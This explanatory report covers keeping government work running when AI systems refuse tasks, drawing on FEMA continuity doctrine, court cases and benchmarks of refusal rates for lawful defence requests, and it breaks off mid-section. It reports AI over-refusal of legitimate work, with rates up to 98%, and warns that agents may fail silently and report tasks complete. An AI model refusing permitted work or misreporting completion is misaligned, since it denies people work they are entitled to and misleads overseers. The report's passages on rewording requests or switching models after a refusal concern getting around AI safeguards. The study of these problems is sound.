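# Keeping government running when its AI systems refuse a task

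## What it means for a government AI system to refuse, and why planners must prepare for it

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems for work such as intelligence analysis, scientific literature reviews and computer network defence. Many of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and produce answers or, with access to other software, carry out tasks. Such a system sometimes refuses a task, meaning that it declines on grounds of safety, ethics, law or its supplier's policy. An over-refusal is a refusal of a legitimate request that the system's own rules are not meant to block. Planning for refusal means ensuring that urgent public work continues after a system declines it, while leaving the system able to refuse to take part in an abuse.

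In 2025 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) attributes the refusals to the agency having the general commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's mission. In an email from negotiations that ran from December 2025 to March 2026, the writer still called the problem "almost resolved", which suggests that the fix took some time. The judge's account does not describe the requests or call them urgent.

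Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, faced an urgent form of the same problem in July 2026, when it found an intruder in its systems and needed to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Its staff first sent the logs to leading commercial models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked these requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not tell a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (anyone can download and run it), on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A government cyber response team would handle the same kind of logs.

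### Three levels of refusal

The California court described three layers of protection around the commercial Claude: the model's training, real-time safeguards, and a usage policy. Refusals arise at each of these layers, and a remedy for one often doesn't work for another.

| Level | Cause | Duration | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model refusal | Training has led the model to decline requests of this kind | Often a single answer | Reword the request or add context; try another model; obtain a version for government use |
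| Classifier block | A separate screening program scores the input or output as dangerous | Until the vendor changes the filter or its settings | Ask the vendor for an exemption; use a system without that filter |
| Vendor withdrawal | The vendor or a government order suspends or ends the service | Days, months or permanently | Negotiate, go to court or replace the service |

Whether a model refuses depends heavily on how a request is worded, since the model has little else to go on and cannot check who is asking. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, examined real exchanges from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" made a refusal more likely even when the students had said they were defenders. Campbell wrote for Scale, an AI vendor with an interest in the subject,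 but the finding fits what happened at Hugging Face.

A safety classifier is a separate program that screens a model's inputs or outputs and can block either, and its behaviour can change suddenly. In May 2025 Jack Darcy, an Australian software developer, found that an update to Google's Gemini had disabled his applications, which turn victims' accounts of sexual violence into structured reports for legal use. He had set the safety filters to allow such material, but the system blocked it anyway. By Darcy's account in Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, the users included therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies, and some got stuck in the middle of intake interviews. The symptoms suggest that the filters were responsible, though Google had acknowledged the report without explaining the cause.

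An agency can sometimes avoid classifier blocks entirely by buying a product without them. The California court found that Claude Gov's monitoring safeguard only records risk scores and cannot intervene, and that Anthropic cannot see the scores. But even when no classifier blocks a request, a model can still decline it because of its training.

Vendor withdrawal means losing the whole service. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer after a US export control directive required it to suspend access by foreign nationals, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days. Another law firm, Steptoe, treated the episode as a continuity problem and advised against letting anything critical depend on a single model. Harris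 and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, reported that the controls ended on 30 June, eighteen days after they began, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that Fable 5 was available again to users worldwide.

The larger withdrawal of that year began on 27 February, when President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. In both cases a government order cut off the service. Anthropic's usage policy for defence work had forbidden lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the limit was purely contractual, and the company had no technical means to enforce it. The policy itself did not shut off any service; agencies lost access when the government and Anthropic could not agree on it. Changing the model on a network is quick, but retraining the people who rely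 on it takes much longer, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*

### Continuity of operations, fail-safe and fail-operational

The *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2018) from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) defines continuity of operations as an organisation's ability to continue its essential functions, provide essential services and deliver core capabilities during a disruption. An essential function is work that an agency must keep doing, or resume quickly, in any emergency. The definition of continuity of operations covers any disruption to normal operations, so it applies to an AI system's refusal that stops an essential function, just as it applies to a flood.

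Engineers distinguish two ways of designing for failure. A fail-safe system stops in a harmless state when a part fails. The usual example is a train's air brake. Air pressure in a pipe along the train holds the brakes off, so if a hose bursts, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. A fail-operational system keeps working when a part fails, perhaps at a lower level. Some airliners have automatic landing systems of this type because an aircraft close to the ground has no harmless way to stop. If one of the system's several autopilot channels fails at that height, the others complete the landing.

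To a vendor, a refusal looks fail-safe because the model produces no output that could do harm. But for an agency in the middle of an outbreak or an attack, stopping may be the harmful outcome. A function can be fail-operational even if one of its components is fail-safe, provided that something else takes over the work in time. Deciding which tasks that backup should accept is harder. If it performs every task the first system declined, the function keeps running but loses whatever protection the refusal gave.

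### Why a refusal is not an outage

Existing continuity plans deal with computer outages, which are easier to detect than refusals. Monitoring tools report an outage because the system is down, but a system that refuses a task is still running normally and returns a well-formed answer. A backup that starts automatically only when a connection fails will therefore not take over. Deflections, which are answers that avoid the question without openly refusing it, are even harder to detect.

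Unlike a power cut, a refusal may indicate a problem with the request. The request may be unlawful, or an intruder may be using the account. Sending every refused task straight to another system could mean missing such problems. Someone has to check the reason for the refusal, which takes time that may not be available in an emergency.

After a refusal, a user may be able to reword the question or try a second model and get a full answer within a minute. Many refusals therefore cause little disruption, but the chance of a quick answer also encourages staff to keep trying when they should be starting the fallback, and a fault can go unreported because somebody eventually found a way around it.

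Finally, refusals cluster around certain subjects, whereas an outage interrupts every task. Those subjects include attack code and sexual violence, as in the cases above, and probably infectious disease, and emergency staff cannot avoid them. An agency that has used a model for months on correspondence and meeting notes may have seen no refusals and still know very little about how the model will behave in a crisis. Vendors may not know either. In Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, a source close to the negotiations said the companies do not fully understand how their models will respond in certain scenarios, or why.

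### The two errors

A system that sometimes refuses can err by refusing a legitimate task or by performing an abusive one. Other things being equal, any rule that prevents more of one error will produce more of the other.

A little arithmetic shows what the balance depends on. Let *p* be the probability that a given request is abusive, *A* the harm if the system performs an abusive task, and *D* the harm if it refuses a legitimate one. Refusing does less expected harm than complying when

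*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *D*.

If an abuse would do a hundred times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, refusing is the better choice once the probability of abuse, *p*, passes about 1%. If an emergency makes the two equally harmful, *p* has to pass 50%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure *p* well when attackers and defenders send the same text. Planners can, however, change *D*, the harm that delay does to the agency, which a model or classifier usually can't estimate reliably. A fallback that takes over quickly makes a wrongful refusal less harmful and so weakens the case for loosening the system's limits. This benefit disappears if the fallback also performs the abusive tasks that the system refused.

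The protective value of refusal is the harm prevented when AI systems decline to help with an abuse of power. Anthropic defended its two limits on military use partly on grounds of reliability. It did not believe that Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare dependably, and it warned that surveillance with Claude could collect more about Americans than the user intended. It also argued that existing law was not written for AI-enabled surveillance, so limiting the military to "all lawful uses", the term the Pentagon wanted, would leave a gap. Underlying these arguments is an older concern about abuse by officials, who have needed many people to carry out their orders, any of whom could decline. People outside government can also misuse AI. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking scientists whose use of its models could support the development of biological weapons, according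 to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

Emergency paralysis occurs when an urgent, lawful task fails because an AI system declined it and no substitute was found in time. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, raised this fear after the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Fortune (2026) quoted him asking what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next such operation and left US personnel at risk. Axios reported that Claude was then the only model available in the military's classified systems. Pentagon officials also objected on principle that decisions about military force belong to the military, which answers to an elected president, and they considered it unworkable to argue with a supplier over individual uses. Michael's example was hypothetical,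 but Hugging Face faced a real refusal during an attack and coped because it had the machines and skill to run a model itself.

US courts have given these concerns different weight under different statutes. The California court found no sign that the CDC thought the refusals malicious or even negligent, and in August 2026 it ruled against the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges had evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. They considered it reasonable to fear deaths if the model refused during active operations, whatever the developer's intent. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer objected in *Supply Chain Risk Designation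 Upheld* (2026) that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals the court relied on. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Continuity planners can leave motive to the courts, because a refusal stops the task whatever the reason for it.

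### The steps of a plan

Agencies are giving AI systems longer pieces of work, which raises the cost of a refusal halfway through. The CDC had roughly 100 AI uses in 2025, and FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses* puts the share of agentic tools, which carry out specific tasks autonomously, at almost 10%. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an incident, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise urged incident responders to plan their tools around the problem. A backup model is only one part of a plan, which runs in this order:

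1. **Map.** List the essential functions that depend on AI. For each one, set the maximum tolerable delay, the longest it can wait before the harm becomes unacceptable.
2. **Test.** Put realistic, lawful emergency requests to each system and count the refusals and deflections. Repeat the test after every update.
3. **Arrange fallbacks.** Decide what takes over and in what order, including a manual fallback, a rehearsed way for people to do the task without the AI system.
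4. **Contract.** Secure backup suppliers, and agree terms on refusals, notice of changes and exit.
5. **Escalate.** Pass a refused task to a named person with the authority to decide what happens next.
6. **Override.** Set the conditions for break-glass access, emergency access that overrides a normal restriction, leaves a record and undergoes review afterwards.
7. **Judge.** Put abusive requests through the finished arrangements, fallbacks and overrides included, and see whether anything or anyone still declines them.

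## Listing which essential functions depend on AI

US agencies already have a procedure for listing the work they cannot stop, and they can record their dependence on AI in the worksheets for that procedure. Federal executive agencies follow the Federal Continuity Directives, binding instructions that FEMA issues under Presidential Policy Directive 40 (PPD-40), the national continuity policy of 2016. States, local governments and private organisations can use FEMA's Continuity Guidance Circular, updated in August 2024, which recommends much the same steps.

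### The tiers of essential functions

Under FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024), an agency first lists every major function that a statute, regulation or presidential directive gives it. It then separates the essential functions from those that can wait until an emergency is over.

The top tier consists of eight National Essential Functions, which are responsibilities of the federal government as a whole, such as defending the country and responding to disasters. The bottom tier consists of Mission Essential Functions, the work an agency must do to fulfil its own charter. One of FEMA's is to lead and coordinate recovery after a disaster. The middle tier, Primary Mission Essential Functions, consists of the mission functions that must run continuously to sustain a national function. Agencies propose candidates for this tier, an interagency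 board reviews them, and the president's homeland security adviser approves them. Some agencies have no functions in this tier.

States have more freedom. FEMA advises them to identify their own essential functions, relate these to the national ones where that makes sense, and group them in tiers instead of ranking them in a single list. Priorities can also change with circumstances. For example, snow ploughing may be essential only in winter.

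An AI system is part of the equipment and systems that an essential function uses, not an essential function itself. If an outside vendor runs it, it is also an external dependency, FEMA's term for a vital service from a partner outside the agency's authority. Planners should enter a hosted model under both headings, because the agency must tell external partners when an essential function relies on their service. The vendor then at least knows whom to warn before it changes a filter.

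### From the function to the task

Every essential function has a Mission Owner, the senior official accountable for it. Under FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024), this official leads a business process analysis and a business impact analysis of the function.

The process analysis records how the work gets done. Its eleven steps are:

1. Identify the outputs, with deadlines and standards.
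2. Identify the leaders who direct the work.
3. Identify the staff who do it, with their skills and clearances.
4. List the equipment and systems.
5. List the information and data.
6. List the sites.
7. List the supporting activities inside the agency.
8. List the external dependencies.
9. Describe the work from start to finish, noting when each input is needed and whether a reduced output would be tolerable.
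10. Work out the budget for at least 30 days of disruption.
11. Have the Mission Owner confirm that the account is right.

In steps 2, 4, 6, 7 and 8, the agency also records a maximum tolerable delay, which FEMA calls maximum tolerable downtime. "Delay" is the better word for AI because a system can refuse a task while still running. FEMA requires agencies to be able to perform all their essential functions within 12 hours of activating a continuity plan, but many emergency tasks have to resume much sooner.

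A single task can usually be interrupted for less time than the function it belongs to. One of FEMA's sample outputs is a report that reaches the president within two hours of a disaster, to support a decision on declaring a major disaster. Suppose a language model summarises the field reports for it, final approval takes 20 minutes, and analysts would need 70 minutes to write the summary themselves. If the model refused, the analysts would have to start by minute 30, so the report would be late if nobody noticed the refusal until minute 45.

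### Scoring the loss

The business impact analysis estimates what could interrupt the function and how badly. The agency identifies threats, rates the likelihood of each from 1 to 5, rates its own vulnerability, checks the maximum tolerable delay, rates the impact, and multiplies:

Risk = Likelihood × Vulnerability × Impact.

The impact score depends largely on the delay. A disruption that lasts longer than the delay scores 5, a shorter one scores 4, and one where a contingency arrangement keeps the function running with almost no interruption scores 3.

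The threat list for AI needs separate lines for a model refusal, a classifier block and a vendor withdrawal, because they differ in likelihood and duration. A state agency that uses a model to translate evacuation warnings might rate a refusal as unlikely (2), its vulnerability as high (4) and the impact as severe (5), which multiply to 40 out of a possible 125. Preparing translated templates might lower vulnerability to 2 and impact to 3, for a score of 12. The scores help to compare threats but do not measure harm, and FEMA calls the formula a simplified example. The likelihood score is also a guess until someone has tested the model.

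FEMA's general approach fits a refusal poorly in one respect, because it concentrates on the effects of a disruption rather than the cause. FEMA reasons that different causes often have similar effects, and gives the example of a spare that can replace lost equipment whatever caused the loss. This reasoning holds when a vendor withdraws its product. But the cause of a refusal affects the choice of substitute, because a second product built on the same model may decline the same request. It also affects whether anyone should do the task at all.

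### Whether the rules mention AI, and whether they still apply

Neither the 2024 directive on essential functions nor the circular's question lists for the two analyses mention AI. FEMA's category of equipment and systems covers any digital application that a function needs, which would include AI. But an agency that follows the forms literally will record a language model as it would a spreadsheet program, with an owner, a hosting site and a tolerable downtime. The forms have no place to record which kinds of request the model declines.

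The legal basis for these documents has changed since FEMA wrote them. FEMA's *Continuity Planning Framework for the Federal Executive Branch* (2023), the first directive in the series, rests partly on Executive Order 13961 of December 2020. On 19 January 2025, the White House's *Executive Order on the Partial Revocation of Executive Order 13961* (2025) removed five of that order's eight sections and referred to a new memorandum of the same date, also called "National Continuity Policy". Two months later, a new president ordered a review of all national continuity policies within 180 days, with recommendations on what to revise, rescind or replace.

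Even so, the directives seem to have stayed in use. The Department of Energy's *Continuity Programs* (2026), an internal order dated 5 August, lists PPD-40 and all three directives among its references. FEMA's *Continuity Resources*, an undated public list of its continuity documents, includes the same three directives and no successors. A planner can therefore use them, but should check for a successor before copying any requirement into a plan.

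### What to add for AI

Seven extra entries for each task make the existing worksheets usable for AI.

| Entry | What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The specific step that the model performs, with a sample request | Nobody can test the model on the real work |
| Model and version | The exact product and version, and whether the vendor can change it without notice | An update changes the refusals and nobody connects the two |
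| Vendor | The company that makes the model and every company between it and the agency | The agency calls a reseller that cannot change anything |
| Safety classifiers | Which filters screen inputs and outputs, who controls them, and the current settings | Staff reword requests that a filter will block anyway |
| Maximum tolerable delay | The time limit for this task, counted from when the request was due | Staff keep retrying until the deadline has passed |
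| Substitute | The system or people that take over, and what they need to start | The backup lacks the data, the access or the training |
| Stops or slows | Whether the work ends without the model or continues at a lower rate | The agency prepares for the wrong problem |

The version entry would have helped at the CDC, because a list with only "Claude" on it would not have shown whether staff had the commercial version or Claude Gov.

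Agencies should base the maximum tolerable delay on the harm that waiting does. Staff who are used to getting answers in seconds may say they need them that fast, even though the same work took a day before they had the model and nobody suffered. But the old manual time no longer applies if the agency has since cut the number of people who do the task because a model does most of it.

Whether losing a model stops work or only slows it depends partly on volume. Suppose a model sorts aerial photographs by severity of damage and the agency must have the results within 12 hours. Eight trained people who can each sort 50 photographs an hour will finish 2,400 in six hours, so losing the model only slows the work. After a larger storm there may be 9,600 photographs, which would take the same people 24 hours. The function would then have failed because it missed the agency's deadline, even though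 everyone was still working. The entry should therefore state the largest volume the substitute can handle in the time allowed.

### Dependencies that nobody has written down

Many agencies use AI models that they didn't buy separately. A contractor may build a model into a case-management or mapping platform, and the agency's contract may name only the platform. Military users, for instance, got access to Claude through Maven, a Pentagon data platform. In these cases the agency usually has no direct relationship with the model's vendor, and the vendor may not know that an essential function relies on its model. FEMA's rule about notifying partners then covers only the company the agency contracts with.

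FEMA suggests asking external partners whether they have a continuity plan. An agency also has to ask its AI suppliers which models their products use and for which features, who can change those models, and what a user sees when a model declines a request. The last question matters because a platform may turn a refusal into a blank field or a generic error message, which staff will then report as a software fault. The agency should ask its backup supplier the same questions, since two competing products may run on the same vendor's model.

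Staff are the other source of these dependencies. An analyst may paste field reports into a chatbot on a personal account because it is faster, and a team may come to rely on this before any manager hears of it. To find such uses, an interviewer can sit with the person who does the task, go through the last real emergency from the first request to the finished output, and ask at each step what was open on the screen. This works better than asking people which AI systems they use, which tends to produce a list of approved ones. People will answer more honestly if managers have promised not to punish them for what they disclose. Purchase records, browser extensions and network logs can fill some gaps, but they don't cover private phones. Exercises with the AI switched off reveal dependencies that interviews miss.

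The finished map needs protection because it shows in one place which public services depend on which model and how long each can run without it. An attacker could use it to choose what to attack or when. FEMA warns that information may need a higher classification once it is compiled with other information.

### What public inventories show, and an Australian rule

For a first list of systems to ask about, an agency can use the yearly inventory of AI use cases that the Office of Management and Budget requires most federal agencies to publish. An entry typically gives the system's purpose, its stage of deployment, and whether the agency considers the use "high-impact", meaning that the output could significantly affect people's rights or safety.

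The public inventory omits much of what a continuity planner needs. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from listing individual uses, and other agencies withhold sensitive ones, so the public record has the least detail about the work where a refusal could be most dangerous. The inventory also doesn't link systems to essential functions or specify how long a delay would be tolerable. For example, nobody could tell from the CDC's total number of AI uses which outbreak tasks would stop if one model became unavailable.

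The "high-impact" label can mislead continuity planners because it concerns the harm an AI system might do by producing a bad output, not the harm that follows when it produces none. A model that helps decide who qualifies for a benefit may be high-impact even though caseworkers could manage without it for several days. A program that sorts damage photographs for engineers may rank low on the same scale, yet losing it could delay a rescue team by half a day.

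Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology policy for the national government, published a technical standard for AI in 2025 that covers systems from design to retirement and requires agencies to create business continuity plans for them. Agencies following it start with the AI system and plan for its disruption, whereas US doctrine starts with the function and does not single out AI. The Australian method makes it harder to overlook a system that an agency has knowingly deployed. It helps less with a model inside a contractor's platform or on an employee's phone, which an agency may not regard as its own system. An agency might also satisfy the rule with a plan written only for outages, without anyone having considered refusals. An agency that uses both methods can compare the two lists and look more closely at any system or task that appears on only one.

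### A worked example: a state emergency agency

The table below fills in the entries for an imaginary state agency with five functions, ranked by maximum tolerable delay. The models, delays and triggers are invented, and a real agency would have to set its own.

| Function | Task the model performs | Model and route | Possible trigger for a refusal | Maximum tolerable delay | Substitute | Without the model |
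|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning messages | Translates evacuation alerts into six languages | Model A, fixed version, direct contract | Details of a toxic chemical release | 10 minutes | Templates translated in advance | Translation stops; the English alert still goes out |
| Shelter allocation | Matches evacuees' medical and family needs to free beds | Model A, version unknown, inside a contractor's platform | Accounts of domestic violence | 2 hours | County staff with bed lists and telephones | Slows |
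| Damage assessment | Sorts aerial photographs by severity | Model B, inside an imagery company's product | Photographs showing bodies | 12 hours | County staff and engineers | Slows; fails above about 4,800 photographs |
| Disease surveillance | Extracts symptoms and locations from hospital notes | Model A, updated by the vendor, health department's account | Questions about how a pathogen spreads | 24 hours | Epidemiologists reading a sample of notes | Slows; small clusters may go unseen |
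| Benefit claims | Summarises documents and identifies missing papers | Model C, inside the claims system | Identity documents and bank details | 5 days | Caseworkers | Slows; a backlog builds up |

Some problems appear only when the rows are compared. Model A supports warnings, shelters and disease surveillance, so its vendor's withdrawal would disrupt all three on the same day. FEMA tells agencies to look for such consolidated points of failure, but three Mission Owners who each analyse only their own function could easily miss this one. County staff are also the substitute in two rows. Each row assumes that they are free, but after a hurricane the agency would need them for both jobs at once.

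The top row shows why it matters to name the task. Without the model, an officer can still write and send the English alert, but people who cannot read English lose out. That gap is narrow and cheap to fix in advance, whereas an entry reading "alert system: uses AI" would have suggested a much larger and vaguer problem.

Ranking functions by how long they can be delayed shows which ones the agency must be able to replace fastest, but not which matter most. Benefit claims come last because families can usually wait a few days, but a backlog affecting thousands of households may do more harm than a slow afternoon at the shelters. FEMA therefore lists the impact of not doing the work and the leadership's priorities alongside tolerable downtime. The order can also change during an emergency. A 24-hour limit for disease surveillance may be acceptable in an ordinary week but far too long once hospitals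 report an unfamiliar illness.

### How the map goes wrong

The most common mistake in making the map is to list systems instead of tasks. Inventories and software licences are organised by system, so a planner who starts from them will produce a row such as "general-purpose assistant, low risk". That row might cover both a press officer who drafts newsletters and an epidemiologist who asks how a dangerous virus spreads. The model will probably never refuse the press officer, but it may refuse the epidemiologist in the first hour of an outbreak, and a planner could not tell this from the row. Listing tasks takes longer because it requires interviewing the people who do the work, but agencies can limit the effort by starting with the functions that have the shortest tolerable delay.

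A map also goes out of date. Federal agencies must review their mission and primary mission functions every two years, and FEMA otherwise leaves updates of the impact analysis to each agency's discretion. That interval suits buildings and staffing plans, but a vendor can change a model's behaviour overnight. The Gemini update that disabled Jack Darcy's applications would have made a map completed the week before inaccurate. Staying on a fixed version of the model helps for as long as the vendor supports it, although the vendor may still change a separate safety classifier around it.

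Each row therefore needs the date someone last confirmed it and a list of events that should prompt a new check. These events include a new model version or filter setting, a contractor's switch to a different supplier, a new use that staff have found for an old tool, and the departure of someone listed in the map as a substitute. The agency can watch for some of these itself, but it will learn of changes inside a contractor's platform only if the contractor is required to report them.

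## Testing how often models refuse lawful defence work

An agency can give the model a few hundred of its own requests, count the refusals, and use the measured rate to replace the guessed likelihood in its risk worksheet. Published rates vary too widely to use instead. They range from 0% to 98% for defence questions, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, has scored near both ends of that range.

### Sampling the agency's own requests

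The tester takes the list of tasks from the map of essential functions and, for each task, draws requests at random from the logs of past work. Requests from quiet months contain little of the language that triggers refusals, so the tester also needs a separate set from exercises and past emergencies.

The closest published example is *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 2,390 exchanges from the student cyber-defence competition that Campbell wrote about for Scale. It found that three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (closing weaknesses in a computer before an attacker finds them), 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for log analysis. An agency that knew only the average would have misjudged all three tasks, so a test should report a separate rate for each.

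A lawyer and people who do the work should then independently mark each request as lawful or unlawful, and set aside any they disagree on. The test also needs some requests that a model should refuse, or a system that does whatever anyone asks would get a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a test of biology questions, includes 15 such requests. Its other 141 are in matched sets of three, which ask for the same work on a harmless, a borderline and a dangerous target. A defence tester could ask for a plan to watch an enemy supply depot and then for the same plan aimed at an opposition party's office. A model that refuses both equally often is obstructing lawful work without giving any special protection against abuse.

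A model that does not refuse a task may still do it badly. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945 and checked their recommendations against the law of war. Recommendations from models small enough to run on field equipment violated that law in nearly 70% of cases. Choosing a model only for its low refusal rate could therefore lead to more unlawful recommendations.

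### Testing the system that staff actually use

The system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places ahead of every user's request, can considerably change how often a model refuses. Even telling the model what its job is, a natural choice for an agency, can increase refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that giving small open-weight models a legal role multiplied their refusals of harmless requests by 2 to 20. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), apparently an earlier version of the same study, found a much weaker effect in German than in French and predicted that military users would have the same problem.

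Campbell and colleagues found something similar when users said they were authorised. Models refused 21.8% of requests containing such a statement and 11.6% of the rest. Part of that gap could exist because students mostly mentioned their role when asking for something sensitive. But when the researchers reworded those requests to leave the statement out, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the statement itself seems to cause some refusals.

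How much the system prompt changes the refusal rate depends on the model. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts on five models. The refusal rate changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the others. The questions were about biology, and a defence test might give different numbers, so the only safe course is to test with the agency's real system prompt, account, filters and languages.

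Real defence requests may be too sensitive to send to a public service. Li and colleagues, facing a related problem, replaced country names with labels such as "Nation A" and described weapons only by general type. An agency can do the same for early trials. But small changes in wording affect refusals, so the agency should run the final test with the original text on the network where staff will use the model.

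### Sorting the outputs

Counting refusals alone misses several ways a request can fail. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) uses categories that an agency can adopt with little change.

| Output | What staff see | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | The work they asked for, right or wrong | Check its quality separately |
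| Refused | A statement that the model will not help, for reasons of safety or policy | Seek another version or use the substitute |
| Deflected | General advice or a change of subject | Count it as a failure and teach staff to recognise it |
| Blank | Nothing | Find out which filter blocked the request and who controls it |
| Lacking information | A statement that the model does not know enough | Supply the missing documents; do not count it as a refusal |

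Reading every output by hand is slow, so the researchers sorted them in two stages. A program searched each output for about 60 words and phrases that often appear in refusals, such as "I can't", "unfortunately" and "policy". A second language model, acting as judge, then classified the outputs that contained at least one. When the researchers used the judge alone, it marked many complete answers as refusals, probably because the violent content triggered its own safety training.

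The two-stage method, by contrast, can miss vague answers. If one contains none of the marker words, the program counts it as a full answer and the judge never sees it. Staff should therefore read a random sample of the outputs marked as answered. Three judges agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time, but they could all be making the same mistakes, and the researchers had not yet checked them against human labels.

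### How many requests are enough

For some tasks the tester will see no refusals at all and will need to know how much that proves. Let *p* be the true refusal rate. The probability of getting through 300 requests without a refusal is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or just under 1%.

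The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for *n* requests without a refusal the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The bound is about 10% after 30 requests without a refusal, 3% after 100, and 0.1% after 3,000. The rule no longer applies once a refusal occurs. One refusal in 300 requests raises the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the tester drew the requests independently and at random from the relevant work. Running 60 requests five times each does not count as 300 trials, because repeats of the same request resemble one another. Repeats are still useful because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Weidener and colleagues ran each of their requests five times. The bound also applies only to the whole mix of tasks. If the 300 requests are split equally among ten tasks, each task has only 30, and its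 bound is about 10%. An agency with a limited budget should concentrate on the tasks that can be delayed least.

Even a 1% refusal rate may be too high for an agentic tool that does a job in many steps. If each of ten steps has a 1% chance of refusal, independent of the others, about 9.6% of jobs will include at least one refusal. Campbell and colleagues warned that an agent could fail silently at such a step and report the task as complete. Testers should therefore run whole jobs and check the finished work as well as the individual answers.

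### The EdgeRunner test: up to 98% refused

EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells language models to the military, reported the highest refusal rates. For FitzGerald and colleagues' main test, US Army veterans wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The principal author had served 20 years in the Special Forces. The company asked for questions that soldiers would realistically and commonly ask but that a model might classify as unsafe, and used them to test 31 public models and 3 military ones. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

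| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7 | 33.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7 | 69.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8 | 98.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 97.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

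Among the public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most questions and GPT-5 Nano the fewest. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest rate of outright refusal. FitzGerald and colleagues attributed blank outputs to runtime filters, but they inferred this from the outputs and did not confirm it with the vendors. A vendor can change or remove a runtime filter much more easily than behaviour learned in training.

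A model trained for military use can refuse almost as often as the general model it was built from. EdgeRunner 20B, which is gpt-oss-20b with further training on military material, refused 96.7% of the questions, while gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0%. Settings also affect the results. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 16.6% with it on, so an agency needs to test again even if it changes only this setting.

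EdgeRunner chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these figures do not measure how often models would refuse a soldier on an ordinary day. The company also has a commercial interest in showing that general models serve soldiers badly. It has not published the 221 questions, so outsiders cannot check whether they are all as legitimate as it claims.

Models refused less often on a larger, machine-written set of questions. Three language models wrote and scored new questions that resembled the veterans' but differed in content and wording, and the researchers kept the best 1,500. Google's Gemma 3 27B refused 18.7% of these, compared with 48.9% of the veterans' questions, and GPT-5.2 refused 80.5%, compared with 95.2%. The tested models ranked in much the same order on both sets, with correlations above 0.9. An agency could use this method to expand a small expert-written test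 for comparing products, but the percentages would not show how often those products would refuse its real work.

The study's other machine-written set, of 1,047 questions, is a poor measure of over-refusal. The researchers generated it by asking for requests that an AI assistant "should refuse". They later filtered out illegal activities, but refusing the remaining requests is not clearly a mistake.

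### ARMOR 2025: less than 2% refused

Researchers at Virginia Tech, funded by the US Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation, got almost the reverse result. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) turned US military texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions. One asks what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. They put the questions to 21 models and counted any output that did not choose A, B or C as a refusal.

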